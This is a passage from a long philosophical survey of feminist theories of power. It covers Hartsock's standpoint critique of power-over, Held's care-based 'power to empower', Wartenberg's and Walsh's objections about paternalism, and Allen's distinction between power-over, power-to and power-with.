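In a market, people meet more or less as strangers, and each cares about what the other wants only so far as it affects the price. The sociologist Peter Blau, one of the exchange theorists Hartsock criticised, used this model to explain power in 1964. If you regularly need my help and have nothing else I want in return, you may have to offer me your compliance, which gives me power over you.

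Hartsock objected that modeling power on market exchange makes it look like control over others, and makes that control look like a fair trade because nobody asks why the same people always have too little. The two ideas are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. An employer can easily believe both that power means getting people to comply and that his workers comply because he pays them.

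The market model doesn't always lead to power-over, however. Talcott Parsons compared power in detail with money, as something that circulates through a society and depends on confidence, but he concluded that power is a society's capacity to pursue collective goals. Hartsock could fairly complain that Parsons hid domination, but he didn't use domination as his model of power.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza is a harder case for Hartsock. He had run his family's trading business in Amsterdam, in about the most commercial society of its time, so premises 3 and 4 both imply that he would have thought of power as control. Instead he identified a thing's power with its ability to exist and act, and he held that two people who join forces have more power together than either has alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the view that power helps to make people and their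 social world what they are goes back to Spinoza, and Arendt is among the later theorists who held a version of it. Yet he argued in his unfinished *Political Treatise* that women should have no share in government, which shows that a man could hold a capacity view of power, even a collective one, and still favour the rule of men.

Hobbes is the other obvious counterexample, but a weaker one. He defines power as a capacity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia, following the philosopher Martin Saar, groups him with Weber because both thought of power as an instrument in the hands of individuals. In the same chapter as his definition, Hobbes also wrote that a man's worth is "as of all other things, his price", meaning what others would pay for the use of his power. This makes him an excellent example for Hartsock of a theorist with a market in mind. His case also shows that the contrast between power-to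 and power-over was not enough for her argument, because she wanted a view on which people's abilities also grow through their relations with each other.

### Boys, girls and Hegel's slave

To support premise 4, Hartsock drew on object relations theory, a branch of psychoanalysis about how children form a self through their earliest relationships. The sociologist Nancy Chodorow had argued that, because women do nearly all the early childcare, a boy learns to be masculine by separating himself from his mother, while a girl can become feminine without such a break. Hartsock inferred that men tend to grow up with firmer boundaries between themselves and others and to experience other people as threats. She found the same pattern in adults in Greek epic, where a warrior wins honour by taking it from another.

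Wylie thinks that if Hartsock's work is essentialist anywhere, in the sense of assuming that all women share a fixed nature, it is here. In 1986 the philosopher Sandra Harding, who had co-edited *Discovering Reality*, raised a damaging problem for this part of the theory. Feminists were tracing certain traits to girls' upbringing by their mothers, but other writers were attributing closely similar traits to a pan-African world view shared by men and women. If African men have the traits too, the way mothers raise girls can't be the whole explanation. Harding suspected that the traits had more to do with being dominated in a power relation, whether colonial or sexual.

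Hartsock said little about psychoanalysis in her later replies to critics. Wylie argues that the rest of the theory holds without it, because adults' work also shapes what they understand. This seems right, but it weakens premise 4. Men who take on care work should then come to see power differently, and so should women who spend their lives in a trading firm.

Hartsock also saw masculine experience in the work of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In his story of the master and the slave, two people each demand that the other recognise them, and they fight until one gives in out of fear of death. She took this as a man's idea of how people meet. Changfoot (2004) disputes her reading, arguing that Hegel's self develops through history and keeps discovering that it has no final truth, which gives it some affinity with feminist ideas of the self.

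The rest of Hegel's story also supports Changfoot. The master's victory is hollow because the only person who recognises him is someone whose opinion he doesn't respect. The slave learns more, because he works on the world and can see himself in what he makes. This is very close to the idea Hartsock took from Marx, so it would be odd to dismiss its source as simply a man's view.

### Four women on power

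To support premise 6, Hartsock compared the men she had criticised with four women who had written about power, most of whom did not write as feminists. Arendt and Hanna Pitkin both treated power as an ability. In a 1953 lecture, the British philosopher Dorothy Emmet separated coercion from other kinds of power, including creative energy and influence that stirs others to act. Berenice Carroll complained in 1972 that peace researchers had made a cult of power by attending to dominant states, and she listed the powers of supposedly powerless people, such as the power to resist and the power to innovate.

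Hartsock drew most on Arendt. She liked Arendt's idea that power belongs to a community, and she thought Arendt had reworked the old heroic ideal so that courage meant starting something among other people instead of defeating them. But she rejected Arendt's separation of politics from labour and the household, and held that a theory of power must also cover work such as cooking and childcare.

The four theorists do resemble one another, as Hartsock noticed, but the resemblance is weak evidence for her explanation. If half of all theorists favoured a capacity view, four picked at random would all favour it one time in 16, and Hartsock didn't pick hers at random. Several well-known women have also written about power mainly as domination, including Beauvoir in 1949. In the same year as Hartsock's book, the philosopher Marilyn Frye argued that total power is unconditional access to other people,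 and that women can challenge men's power by refusing them access. A few years later, the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon went further and called female power "a contradiction in terms, socially speaking".

Hartsock could answer that Frye and MacKinnon were describing the power men have over women, not what power might be. That distinction is reasonable, but the male theorists Dahl and Lukes could use it too, and say they were describing the power politicians and employers have over everyone else.

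There is also little sign that the four women reached their views through women's work. Arendt had no children and ranked labour below political action. She took her model of power from citizens' assemblies and the Mayflower Compact, whose signatories were all men. Pitkin argued partly from the history of the word "power". Being women may have influenced them in ways they didn't mention, and Hartsock would add that the division of labour affects all women, including those who never raise a child. But to show this, she would have needed to compare women who did a lot of such work with women who did little, or with men who did it.

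### Where a theory comes from

Premises 1 to 6 could all be true without the capacity view being better, because a theory with a suspicious origin may still be correct. In another chapter of *Discovering Reality*, Michael Gross and Mary Beth Averill argued that scarcity and competition became themes of evolutionary theory while industrial societies were praising competition in business. Even if they did, a biologist would still have to observe finches to find out whether two species compete for seeds.

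The origin of a belief can still be a good reason to doubt it. A landlord whose tenants are afraid to complain will believe that his flats are dry whether they are or not. His belief might be true by luck, but he ought to go and look. Hartsock's premises imply that theorists of power should check their beliefs too, though they don't establish what the theorists will find. Theorists who have spent their careers among people competing for office or money may have missed forms of power that were common elsewhere.

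Even Lukes later granted part of her case. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as writing in 2005 that how people think about power "may serve to reproduce and reinforce power structures". It is therefore reasonable to ask whom a definition helps, but a definition that helps the powerful may still describe something real. Tenants who want to end a landlord's power over them, for example, need an accurate account of it.

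Hartsock also needed to argue that subordinate people are better placed to understand society, not just differently placed. The usual argument is that they have to understand their superiors to get by, while their superiors don't need to understand them. The political theorist Susan Hekman objected in 1997 that standpoint theorists had promised a more objective picture of society without showing why starting from oppressed people's lives would produce one.

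Wylie replies by asking less of objectivity. She treats it as several good qualities a claim can have, such as fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory power. No claim can have all of them to the greatest degree. A tenant who has lived with damp for ten years has detailed evidence about one building, while a surveyor who has spent an hour in each of 500 buildings can say more about damp in general, so which of them is better placed depends on the question. Wylie adds that researchers with a political stake have sometimes raised the standard of evidence, as feminists did in the social and life sciences when they tested assumptions that nobody had examined.

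This is a good defence of standpoint theory, but it supports a weaker claim than Hartsock wanted. On Wylie's version, researchers have to investigate whether a standpoint helps with a given question. Women's work may be an excellent position from which to study how people become more capable, but a poor one for studying how a central bank gets its way.

### Which women?

In "The Feminist Standpoint", Hartsock said that she was setting aside differences of race and class among women to look for what they had in common. She cited Marx's simplification of capitalism to two classes as a precedent, and admitted that her own simplification risked making lesbians and women of colour invisible.

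Critics thought this had happened. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later explained how such a simplification can go wrong, because an analyst who looks at sex alone tends to treat the most advantaged women as typical. One of her examples was a lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. A court rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had been hiring women all along, though these women were white.

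The objection applies directly to premise 5. Black women did much of the childcare in wealthy white American households, and other women paid them badly for it. A mother may have come to associate power with energy and competence through caring for her children. A maid who left her own children at home to care for them could learn just as much about power-over, and it was often a woman who held that power over her. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins based her version of standpoint theory partly on such workers, whom she called "outsiders within" because they saw white families at close quarters without belonging to them.

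Hartsock rejected the charge that she believed in a fixed female nature. Wylie reports that Hartsock and the sociologist Dorothy Smith were "appalled" that people read their Marxist arguments this way, since their point was that historical conditions shape what people know. Hartsock blamed the misreading on critics who didn't know Marx. Wylie mostly agrees, and says that no viable standpoint theory can assume that women share an essence or that oppressed people automatically know better.

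Hartsock conceded more about differences among women. She came to accept that her simplified model had left no room for them, and in her later work she wrote of several standpoints. She returned to the subject in a new essay, "The Feminist Standpoint Revisited" (Hartsock 1998). By then she was drawing on writers such as Gloria Anzaldúa, who used *la facultad* to mean an ability to sense what lies beneath the surface of a situation, which people develop when they are repeatedly marginalized.

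The revision makes the theory more believable but changes its conclusion. If there are many standpoints, women no longer share a single picture of power to contrast with men's. A feminist can still argue that power-over is only one form of power, but she needs reasons that don't depend on women having a common experience.

### Foucault and the question of who can act

Hartsock's other long dispute was with Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian. Foucault thought that people pay too much attention to kings and laws when explaining power. He traced power through prisons, schools and clinics, where people learn to watch and correct themselves, and he argued that it shapes their desires and their sense of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him defining power as a "multiplicity of force relations" that struggles continually transform, strengthen or reverse.

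Many feminists found Foucault's account of power useful, because much of what keeps women subordinate comes from habit rather than orders, but Hartsock did not. In "Foucault on Power: A Theory for Women?" (1990), she complained that if power is everywhere, it is ultimately nowhere. She argued that his image of a net in which everyone is caught hides how some people dominate others. He also recommended studying power from the bottom up, which she thought came close to making the people at the bottom responsible for their position. And she found it suspicious that philosophers had begun to doubt whether anyone is a subject, an agent who can know and act, just when women and colonised peoples were demanding to be treated as subjects.

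Hartsock extended the criticism to the American philosopher Richard Rorty in *Postmodernism and Political Change* (1996). She accepted that both men were right to attack the "god-trick", the pretence that reason can be independent of the person reasoning. But she objected that they had moved from the belief that reason can know everything to the conclusion that nobody can know anything. She thought people who want to change society need knowledge reliable enough to act on, and that they can have it while admitting that it comes from a particular perspective.

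Hartsock's best-known complaint about Foucault, that power which is everywhere is nowhere, doesn't follow logically, because power can be everywhere and still be much greater in some places than in others. Foucault also wrote that talk of structures of power supposes that "certain persons exercise power over others", so he could say that landlords have power over tenants. He also thought that power relations could change, since his definition of power allows for struggles that reverse the relations of force.

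He doesn't give a reason to prefer one reversal to another. If the tenants took over the building and started evicting people they disliked, that would also be a reversal. Hartsock wanted a theory that could help people decide which changes to fight for. Her criticism is strong here, although a historian might answer that providing one was never his job.

Other feminists disagreed about how much of Foucault to keep. Hekman (1996) collected work by several of them in *Feminist Interpretations of Michel Foucault*. One was Amy Allen, who answered Hartsock's question almost word for word in her chapter title, "Foucault on Power: A Theory for Feminists". Another was Monique Deveaux, whose *Feminism and Empowerment* had first appeared in 1994. Deveaux thought Foucault's picture of power as constant struggle helped feminists stop dividing the world into the powerful and the powerless, but that it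 missed much of what women experience and did not adequately explain how they act.

Foucault's view also creates a difficulty for Hartsock's premise 5. If power shapes what people want and how they see themselves, it has shaped women's experience of caring for others too, and women may value helping others partly because men have rewarded them for it. The philosopher Johanna Oksala, who wants feminists to go on using women's experience as evidence, accepts that experience always reflects power relations. But she points out that what people live through never quite fits the words they have for it, and that this mismatch gives them a starting point for criticising their situation. Hartsock could accept most of this, since she never thought raw experience was enough. But it does mean that when women describe their work as empowering others, somebody still has to ask how the work affects the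 women themselves.

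## Held and the power to help others grow

Hartsock treated childcare as evidence that theorists had overlooked a kind of power, and the American philosopher Virginia Held used childcare as a model for the rest of society. In *Feminist Morality*, Held (1993) asked how moral and political theory would change if theorists started from the relation between a child and the person raising it, instead of an agreement between two adults.

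### Starting from a child

Held had been working on this question for about ten years. Her essay *Non-contractual Society* (1987), first given as a conference paper in 1983, opens with the claim that contemporary society is "in the grip of contractual thinking". Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had explained political authority as something that free people could agree to. Economists had explained markets as voluntary exchanges, and philosophers such as David Gauthier were trying to derive morality from bargains that self-interested people would find rational. Most of these writers began with independent adults. Hobbes suggested imagining men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another.

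Held compared the contract with the relation between a child and a "mothering person", her term for whoever does the work of raising it, and found that they differed in almost every respect. People can choose whom to sign a contract with, but a child can't choose its parents, and parents can't exchange their child for another. Two strangers can often meet their obligations to each other by keeping out of the way, but a baby left alone will die. Parties to a contract also expect something in return, which Held thought was a poor description of why people bring up children. She cited the gerontologist Elaine Brody, who said that in survey after survey 80 to 90 per cent of old people did not want to be a burden on their children.

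The two relations also involve different kinds of power. In contract theory, a stronger party is mainly a threat, and people make agreements partly to protect themselves from him. A mothering person is far stronger than a small child, but she uses much of her strength to help the child become responsible and able to manage without her. Held, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this "a different sort of power" from the kind people get by being better armed or more forceful. She thought a child's power to evoke tenderness might be even more different.

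The best reason to think this is a different kind of power, and not just a gentler use of the same one, is that success means something different. A father who stops his three-year-old from running into the road has got his way. But he also wants her to be able to cross the road by herself at nine, and he can't achieve this by overcoming her will, because she has to learn to judge the traffic. Unlike a man with a sword, who does worse as the other person becomes more capable, the father does better.

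Hanshaw (2018), in *Rawls and Feminism*, uses Held's comparison to criticize the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and he assumed that they would be rational and unconcerned with one another's interests. Hanshaw objects that this picture can't explain relations like the one between a mothering person and her dependants. Rawls could reply that he was describing an imaginary choice, not how people live. But a theorist who imagines only capable adults making that choice may still forget to ask who looks after the people who can't take part in it.

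### Producing change

The American psychiatrist Jean Baker Miller reached a similar view from her work with women patients. She thought many of them were uneasy about having power because they could not reconcile it with being feminine or caring about other people. Miller (1982) therefore redefined power as "the capacity to produce a change", which can mean moving anything from one state to another. By this definition, a woman who teaches a child to read is exercising power, though few people would have called her powerful.

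The definition is too broad to do everything Miller wanted. A landlord who evicts a tenant also produces a change. Miller (2003) later used "power-to" more narrowly, for the ability to make a change "without restricting or forcing others", and contrasted it with power-over. She also denied that one person has to lose power whenever another gains it. This is plainly right about reading, since a teacher who teaches someone to read can still read afterwards. It is less plausible about jobs and offices, since only one candidate can become headmistress.

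Miller's more useful idea was the distinction between temporary and permanent inequality that she had drawn in *Toward a New Psychology of Women* (1976). A temporary inequality exists for the benefit of the weaker party. The parent, teacher or therapist has some ability that the other person lacks, and is supposed to help that person catch up. In a permanent inequality, such as one based on race or sex, nobody assumes that the relationship should end the inequality. Miller thought that societies handled temporary inequality badly because they were so used to the permanent kind.

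Some feminists looked for power inside the person. In 1988 the philosopher Sarah Lucia Hoagland described "power-from-within" as a power of ability, choice and engagement that affects other people without controlling them. The year before, the ecofeminist writer Starhawk had compared it to a seed's inherent power to grow. The image suits children less well than it suits people whom others have discouraged from using their abilities, because a child can't learn to talk unless somebody talks to it. Held's account is about the person who helps the child learn.

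### Wartenberg's challenge

Thomas Wartenberg, a philosopher at Mount Holyoke College, gathered essays by both Miller and Hartsock in *Rethinking Power*. But in *The Forms of Power* (1990), he argued that the power these writers had described, which he called transformative power, was a form of power-over.

His argument depends on what it means to have power over somebody. Tanabe (1998), in *Social Power and Education*, restates Wartenberg's definition with slight changes: A has power over B to the extent that A controls B's "social situation". This means the courses of action open to B, which depend both on B's circumstances and on how B understands them. Someone who takes away B's money changes what B can do. So does someone who convinces B that he has no money left, because B will then stop considering anything he would have to pay for.

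By this standard a parent has a great deal of power over a small child. She decides where he lives, when he goes to bed and much of what he knows about the world. Tanabe's example is a mother who makes her sick child take medicine that he doesn't want. She is using her power to help him, but it is still power over him because he has to take the medicine anyway.

Wartenberg distinguished transformative power from domination by its aim. A dominating party uses power in ways that harm the weaker one or keep him weak, whereas a party using transformative power tries to give him abilities that will reduce the difference between them, until the power is no longer needed. This aim also distinguishes transformative power from ordinary paternalism. A mother who gives her son his medicine every evening is acting for his good, but she could do that indefinitely. If she also teaches him what it is for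 and when to take it, she is working towards a time when he won't need her to. Tanabe makes the same distinction, though he credits the feminist philosopher Eleanor Kuykendall with the idea of a power that aims to end the need for itself.

Held supplied some evidence for Wartenberg's side. Walsh (2019), in *Caregiving and the Abuse of Power*, cites her remark that a carer may have to "yank a child out of the path of an oncoming car", even with enough force to injure him. Such a rescue does not involve the child's own abilities.

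Wartenberg seems right that bringing up a child involves power-over, and that some feminist writers were too quick to present the power to empower as an alternative to it. But it doesn't follow that the power to help someone grow is a kind of power-over. A father can make his daughter sit at the table with a book for ten minutes, and this may help, but he can't make her understand the page by ordering her to. It's also possible to help someone grow without having power over them. If a retired plumber teaches his neighbour to mend her own boiler, he increases her abilities without controlling anything she does, and she can end the lesson whenever she likes. Wartenberg's description fits parents and schoolteachers better than it fits the plumber.

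### Parents, teachers and doctors

Aims are hard to check, and people with power over others nearly always believe their own aims are good. It is easier to check whether the weaker person is becoming independent, can object in the meantime, and can leave.

Most children do become independent of their parents, and in most countries the law ends parental authority at a fixed age whether or not the parents feel ready. Before then a child can object but often can't get her way. Walsh gives the example of a two-year-old who refuses to be strapped into her car seat. Her carer can wait, reason with her or make a game of it, but if these fail, she still has to go into the seat. She also can't leave home. Because she can do so little to protect herself, she depends heavily on other adults, such as relatives, doctors and teachers, who might notice if something is wrong. The relation between parent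 and child also matters over time. Whatever they intend, parents who decide as much for a girl of 15 as they did when she was five are not making themselves unnecessary.

Schools are a more mixed case. A pupil who has learned to solve equations no longer needs anyone to show her how, so in this respect the teacher's power tends to end itself. But the teacher also marks her work, and Tanabe shows that this power depends on people outside the classroom. University admissions staff choose applicants by their grades, so a teacher who never threatens anybody still controls which universities will consider her pupils. Grades also affect how pupils see themselves. A boy who thinks of himself as "only a 'C' student" may never apply to a selective university. The power to grade doesn't shrink as pupils learn more. Grading may be necessary, but it sorts pupils as well as teaching them, so calling all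 of it transformative would be misleading.

Teachers still need their authority. Walsh describes a study by Carol Weinstein of student teachers, some of whom thought that caring for pupils meant only warmth and empathy. They avoided enforcing rules, and some of their classrooms became too chaotic for anyone to learn or be cared for. Pupils told researchers that keeping order is part of being a caring teacher.

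Whether pupils can object matters most when the people in charge are sure they are helping. In *Power Transformers*, a reply to Tanabe, Bingham (1998) suspects that teachers may call their power benevolent mainly to feel better about having it. He thinks the good reason to describe help as power is that it reminds people they can resist it. His main example is Soweto, where about 20,000 schoolchildren marched in June 1976 against a decree that schools must teach partly in Afrikaans, and police fired on them. Bingham calls the policy benevolent in itself, since many future employers spoke the language. This is far too generous to the apartheid government, which was making children learn other subjects in a language that many of them barely knew. But the example supports his point better than he allows, because officials could always say that Afrikaans would help the children find work, and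 it was the children who made it clear that the policy was not for their benefit.

An adult patient usually has more protection than a pupil. She can refuse treatment, ask for another opinion or go to another doctor, if she can afford one and there is one nearby. Walsh points out that a doctor must respect a patient's religious refusal of a blood transfusion, even when the transfusion would probably help her. But patients can't always get what they ask for. A doctor may refuse to give aggressive chemotherapy to someone with advanced cancer because it would harm her without prolonging her life, and offer to relieve her pain instead.

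Many patients recover and stop needing their doctors, but few learn medicine. So the relation can end without the two people becoming equal in ability, although Miller's description of temporary inequality suggests they would. A dying patient won't become independent, and neither will some people with severe disabilities. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter will need care all her life, insists that inequality of power is not the same as domination. If she is right, an unequal relation can be good even if it isn't meant to end.

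A relation isn't good just because it is meant to end, either. A father might beat his son in the sincere belief that this will make him self-reliant, and the son might grow up to be self-reliant. It is also easy to promise independence. Cult leaders often attract recruits by appearing to be teachers who will help them change their lives, and the recruits discover only later that nobody becomes independent of the leader. The treatment of members who disagreed or tried to leave would have been a better warning.

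Judging power by its aim raises a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, a man who rejects patriarchy may still have unjust power over women because of what his society enables him to do. Wartenberg could accept this more easily than most, since he held the unusual view that domination is fundamentally a relation between groups, and that one individual dominates another only as a member of such a group. But a husband who sincerely wants his wife to flourish may then be using transformative power while still belonging to the dominant group. His aims don't settle whether the law should let him control her money, though they are relevant to whether he is a good husband.

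### Care that controls

These cases make paternalism a serious problem for Held. If helping people grow can justify overriding them, a carer needs to know when to stop. Walsh looks for a general limit and can't find one. Carers could use only as much power as they need, but even that may be too much if the benefit is small. They could use only a tiny amount, but then some children would travel without seat belts. They could stop whenever the other person became distressed, but then few frightened children would be vaccinated against measles.

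One of Walsh's cases is a woman called Florence, whose 91-year-old mother-in-law lived alone and didn't want help. Florence pressed her husband to hire someone to bathe her and clean the house, "whether she likes it or not". Walsh says there is too little information to judge whether this was good care. It may have been, if the old woman could no longer wash safely. But it wasn't helping her to grow, and comparing her to a child makes it too easy to forget that she had run her own life for 70 years.

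Walsh suggests that carers should attend to dignity, autonomy and the relationship itself as well as to the other person's quality of life. He quotes a nurse who admitted that staff sometimes held patients by force to take specimens and, because they wanted the patients to get well, forgot to treat them with dignity. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell a carer what to do when autonomy and quality of life conflict. Held's later work goes in a similar direction. Held (2005) explains in *The ethics of care* that after *Feminist Morality* she became convinced that the ethics of care needed more development. She came to hold that people should judge caring relations partly by whether they have become domineering or exploitative. The reply works, but it means that care alone can't be the standard, because one needs some idea of domination to tell good care from bad.

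Critics also object that real mothers can be controlling. Some find it hard to let their children go, and some train them to obey. The philosopher Sara Ruddick, whose work on mothering Held drew on, thought that mothers have to keep their children alive, help them grow and make them acceptable to their society. In an unjust society these demands can conflict. A mother who wants her daughter to be accepted may teach her to defer to men, and so make her less capable. Held can reply that this mother isn't doing what a mothering person should. That is reasonable as long as Held is offering an ideal, but if she also uses the experience of actual mothers as evidence that the ideal is realistic, she has to count the bad experiences too.

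### Who does the mothering

Held's model can also make unpaid work sound nobler than it is. A woman who spends 20 years making other people more capable may end up with no income, no pension and little power to do anything else. This economic objection is connected to the worry about controlling mothers, because a woman whose only position is raising children has a reason to prolong their need for her. Wilson (1988), in *Is a "Feminine" Ethic Enough?*, argued against the philosopher Nel Noddings that an ethic focused on the caring attitude can't lead to a moral society if people apply it inside a patriarchal one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports a harsher criticism, that care ethics is a kind of slave morality in which subordinate people have made a virtue of the work that others forced on them.

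Held did not want women to go on doing this work on the old terms. Her model was a family that was no longer patriarchal, and she distinguished feminist morality from the traditional ideals of motherhood. She also rejected the old assumption that mothering is an instinct and therefore of no interest to moral theory. Bringing up a human being includes teaching it a language and a sense of right and wrong, which is as much a cultural achievement as anything in politics. These replies answer the charge that she admired women's subordination. They leave open how much of the mothering she described would survive if carers had wages, fixed hours and somewhere else to go, though it might well improve.

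Held answered the charge that she thought women naturally caring by saying that a mothering person can be a man, provided he does the work. She avoided the neutral word "parenting" because it suggested that men were already doing their share, though she thought it might become acceptable once they were. Her answer is a good one, and it makes her less dependent than Hartsock was on the idea that women share a standpoint. But she didn't always keep to it. In 1993 she proposed founding better conceptions of power on "the capacity to give birth and to nurture and empower". Men can nurture and empower, but very few can give birth. Held could have left birth out if it doesn't matter to her argument, and if it does, men have at best a secondary place in her account.

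### Grown-up citizens

Even a perfect relation between parent and child may be a poor guide to relations between adults. In the seventeenth century Sir Robert Filmer defended the power of kings by comparing it to a father's power over his children. John Locke, one of the contract theorists Held criticised, replied that parents have power only because children can't yet reason for themselves. He compared it to swaddling clothes, which a child outgrows, and added that the mother has as good a claim to it as the father. Locke had therefore already described a power that is meant to end, but he thought it was the wrong model for politics because citizens are no longer children. Immanuel Kant went further a century later and called a paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable.

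Held objected to treating the contract as the model for everything, but she wasn't proposing that governments treat citizens as a mother treats a small child. In *Rights and Goods* (1984) she had argued that different parts of life call for different moral approaches, and she continued to think that contracts have a proper place in some of them. She also thought that people can make contracts only because others have first brought them up and taught them to trust one another. These arguments are persuasive, but they make her proposal more modest. They give theorists a reason to include dependence in their account of society, but no particular reason to think that a landlord and a tenant should deal with each other as a mother and child would.

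Miller's later idea of mutual empowerment, which she took from her colleagues Judith Jordan and Janet Surrey, fits adults better because it doesn't need one person to be stronger in every respect. The retired plumber can teach his neighbour about boilers, and she can help him with his tax return. Each becomes more capable, and neither has to act as a parent. Still, two people can help each other like this for years without becoming able to act together. If the landlord raises both their rents, they still won't know whether they can organise a rent strike.

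## Allen's three senses of power and how they relate

By the 1990s feminists had written detailed accounts of how men keep women down, and others of how women help people become more capable. The American philosopher Amy Allen thought both kinds of account treated one part of power as the whole. She argued this in an article, *Rethinking Power* (Allen 1998), which shares its title with Wartenberg's collection, and gave a fuller alternative in a book, *The Power of Feminist Theory* (Allen 1999). According to the American Philosophical Association's *Amy Allen* (2013), the book grew out of a dissertation she wrote under the philosopher Nancy Fraser, and its analysis of power-with has been especially influential.

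### What one-sided accounts leave out

Allen objected that theorists of domination can't explain women's agency. She described them as holding that power is a relation between master and subject that creates gender itself. If so, it is hard to see how women have ever changed anything. MacKinnon's own career is difficult for the theory to explain. In the 1970s she argued that sexual harassment at work was a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court agreed. She could rightly reply that one legal victory left most of men's power over women in place, but she would still need a concept for what she and the women who brought such cases were able to do.

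Chandra Talpade Mohanty had made a related criticism in 1988 of how Western feminists wrote about women in poor countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her summary of their view: "Men exploit, women are exploited." She thought this turned the women into passive victims and made Western feminists look like the only people who could act.

Theorists of empowerment have the opposite problem, because they can't explain women's subordination. If power is the capacity to produce a change, as Miller said, a woman who brings up four children has a great deal of it. It is then hard to explain why she can't leave a husband who controls her money. Miller and Held both knew about male domination, so Allen's complaint applies to their definitions more than to their views as a whole. Still, a definition of power should help a reader see what the husband has that his wife lacks.

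In the 1990s, popular writers such as Naomi Wolf and Katie Roiphe, who were called power feminists, complained that feminists had portrayed women as victims. They favoured a more individualistic and self-assertive kind of empowerment than Held's. Allen didn't adopt their position, but she thought they had noticed something that a theory of power should explain.

Like Morriss, Allen asked what people want the concept of power for. Feminists want to understand systematic domination, including domination based on race, class and sexuality, and how women who live under it manage to resist and even enjoy their lives. Allen added that "a bunch of individual acts of resistance" would not end women's subordination, so feminists also need to understand what holds a movement together and allies it with others.

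### The three definitions

Allen begins with a general idea of power as the ability of an actor or set of actors to act. She then defines three senses of the word and identifies a special form of each that matters to feminists.

| Sense | Allen's definition | Special form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power-over | The ability of one or more actors to constrain the choices open to others in a nontrivial way | Domination: power-over that works to the others' disadvantage |
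| Power-to | The ability of an individual actor to attain an end or series of ends | Resistance: power-to that serves to challenge or subvert domination |
| Power-with | The ability of a collectivity to act together for an agreed-upon end or series of ends | Solidarity: power-with whose agreed end is to challenge and finally overturn a system of domination |

All three kinds of power are abilities, so people can have them without using them. Zheng (2022) notes in *Reconceptualizing Solidarity as Power from Below* that power-over needn't be deliberate. It needn't be bad either. A lifeguard who can order swimmers out of the sea has power over them, and most of them are glad that she does. In their review of recent work on the three terms, Pansardi and Bindi (2021) mention the political theorist Mark Haugaard's example of an election. The losing side has to obey a government it voted against,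 but in a well-balanced democracy it may win next time. If the same minority loses every time, Haugaard says, the majority dominates it.

The rent strike shows a flaw in Allen's definition of domination as power-over that works to someone's disadvantage. The tenants constrain the landlord's choices by costing him money, so under this definition they dominate him. Pamela Pansardi, an Italian political scientist, noted in 2012 that some acts of resistance would count as domination on Allen's terms. Zheng's restatement avoids this by saying that domination harms people unjustly. This is a better definition, though readers now need some view of what justice requires before they can tell domination from resistance. That requirement seems unavoidable, since a judge who fines the landlord for the damp also exercises power over him to his disadvantage.

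Zheng also ties power-to more closely to oppressed people than Allen does, describing it as the ability to bring about what one wants in the face of constraints. Under Allen's definition, a landlord has power-to whenever he collects the rent. Allen's definition is more useful because the term "resistance" already covers the special case Zheng describes.

Every definition in the table mentions an actor, so it is unclear how the definitions apply to harm that no particular person causes. The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes oppression that one person inflicts on another from oppression that lies in a society's practices or institutions, and warns against reducing either to the other. Allen answered that anyone who studies a particular relation must also study its background, including the institutions and shared meanings that put people in their positions. In the block of flats, these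 would include the courts and the common belief that renters are less respectable than owners. This is good advice for researchers, but it leaves institutions outside the definition of power-over.

Allen saw the three senses as aspects of a situation, not separate kinds of power. A rent strike, for example, can involve all three. A tenant who is good with figures manages the withheld money, which is power-to. She can only do so because her neighbours have agreed to pay it into one account, which is power-with. The agreement gives them power over the landlord, who still has power over each of them. The strike committee may also pressure a family that wants to pay its rent as usual, which is power-over too.

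Zheng says the three aspects presuppose one another. This is often true but too strong as a general rule, because somebody living alone in the woods has the power to chop firewood without having power over or with anyone.

### Foucault, Butler and Arendt

Allen drew on an unusual combination of three thinkers. From Foucault she took the idea that power makes people able to act as well as restraining them. A girl who learns to be tidy, tactful and attentive to other people's moods may be learning to defer to men, but the same training gives her skills she could use to run a political campaign. Foucault's word for this, *assujettissement*, means both becoming subject to power and becoming a subject who can act. The concept let Allen describe women as both subordinate and capable, partly for the same reasons.

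Allen was less satisfied with Foucault's account of how people fight back. In a section of *The Power of Feminist Theory* on the "limits to the collaboration" between him and feminists, she names resistance, agency and solidarity as the problems.

The American philosopher Judith Butler helped Allen explain resistance. Butler argues that gender exists because people keep repeating certain norms, such as how a woman should dress or sit. Nobody repeats a norm perfectly, and a person can repeat it wrongly on purpose, as when a bride gets married in a dinner jacket. Her gesture depends on everyone knowing what brides are supposed to wear, so she is using the norm to resist it. Butler's account works well for individuals, but it doesn't explain how thousands of people come to act together.

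Allen drew on Arendt's idea of power as acting in concert to explain power-with. Neither Arendt nor Foucault thought that a ruler giving orders was a good model of power, though they would have disagreed about much else.

Arendt also helped Allen with a dilemma about feminist solidarity. If solidarity depends on experiences that all women share, it excludes women whose experiences are different, and they are often the most vulnerable. If feminists stop talking about women as a group, they seem to have no common cause. Allen answered that people can commit themselves to a shared end without being alike. One example, which Arendt greatly admired, is the rescue of October 1943, when non-Jewish Danes hid their Jewish neighbours from the Germans and ferried most of them to Sweden.

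The dilemma can return when a group decides what its shared end will be. Zheng describes a joint interview, after Donald Trump's election, with the labour organiser Jane McAlevey and an organiser of the Women's March. McAlevey pointed out that the largest organisations of women in the United States are trade unions. When asked whether the march would call for a big expansion of unions, the Women's March organiser replied, "That's actually not my topic." An agreement about ends binds people only to the ends that somebody thought to propose, so it could leave out working-class women's concerns even though nobody had excluded these women by defining what a woman is.

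Arendt held that power is legitimate by its nature. Allen disagreed, arguing that people can treat one another with "receptivity and reciprocity" and still use the power they gain to oppress somebody else. She therefore defined solidarity separately, by its aim.

### What the second edition adds

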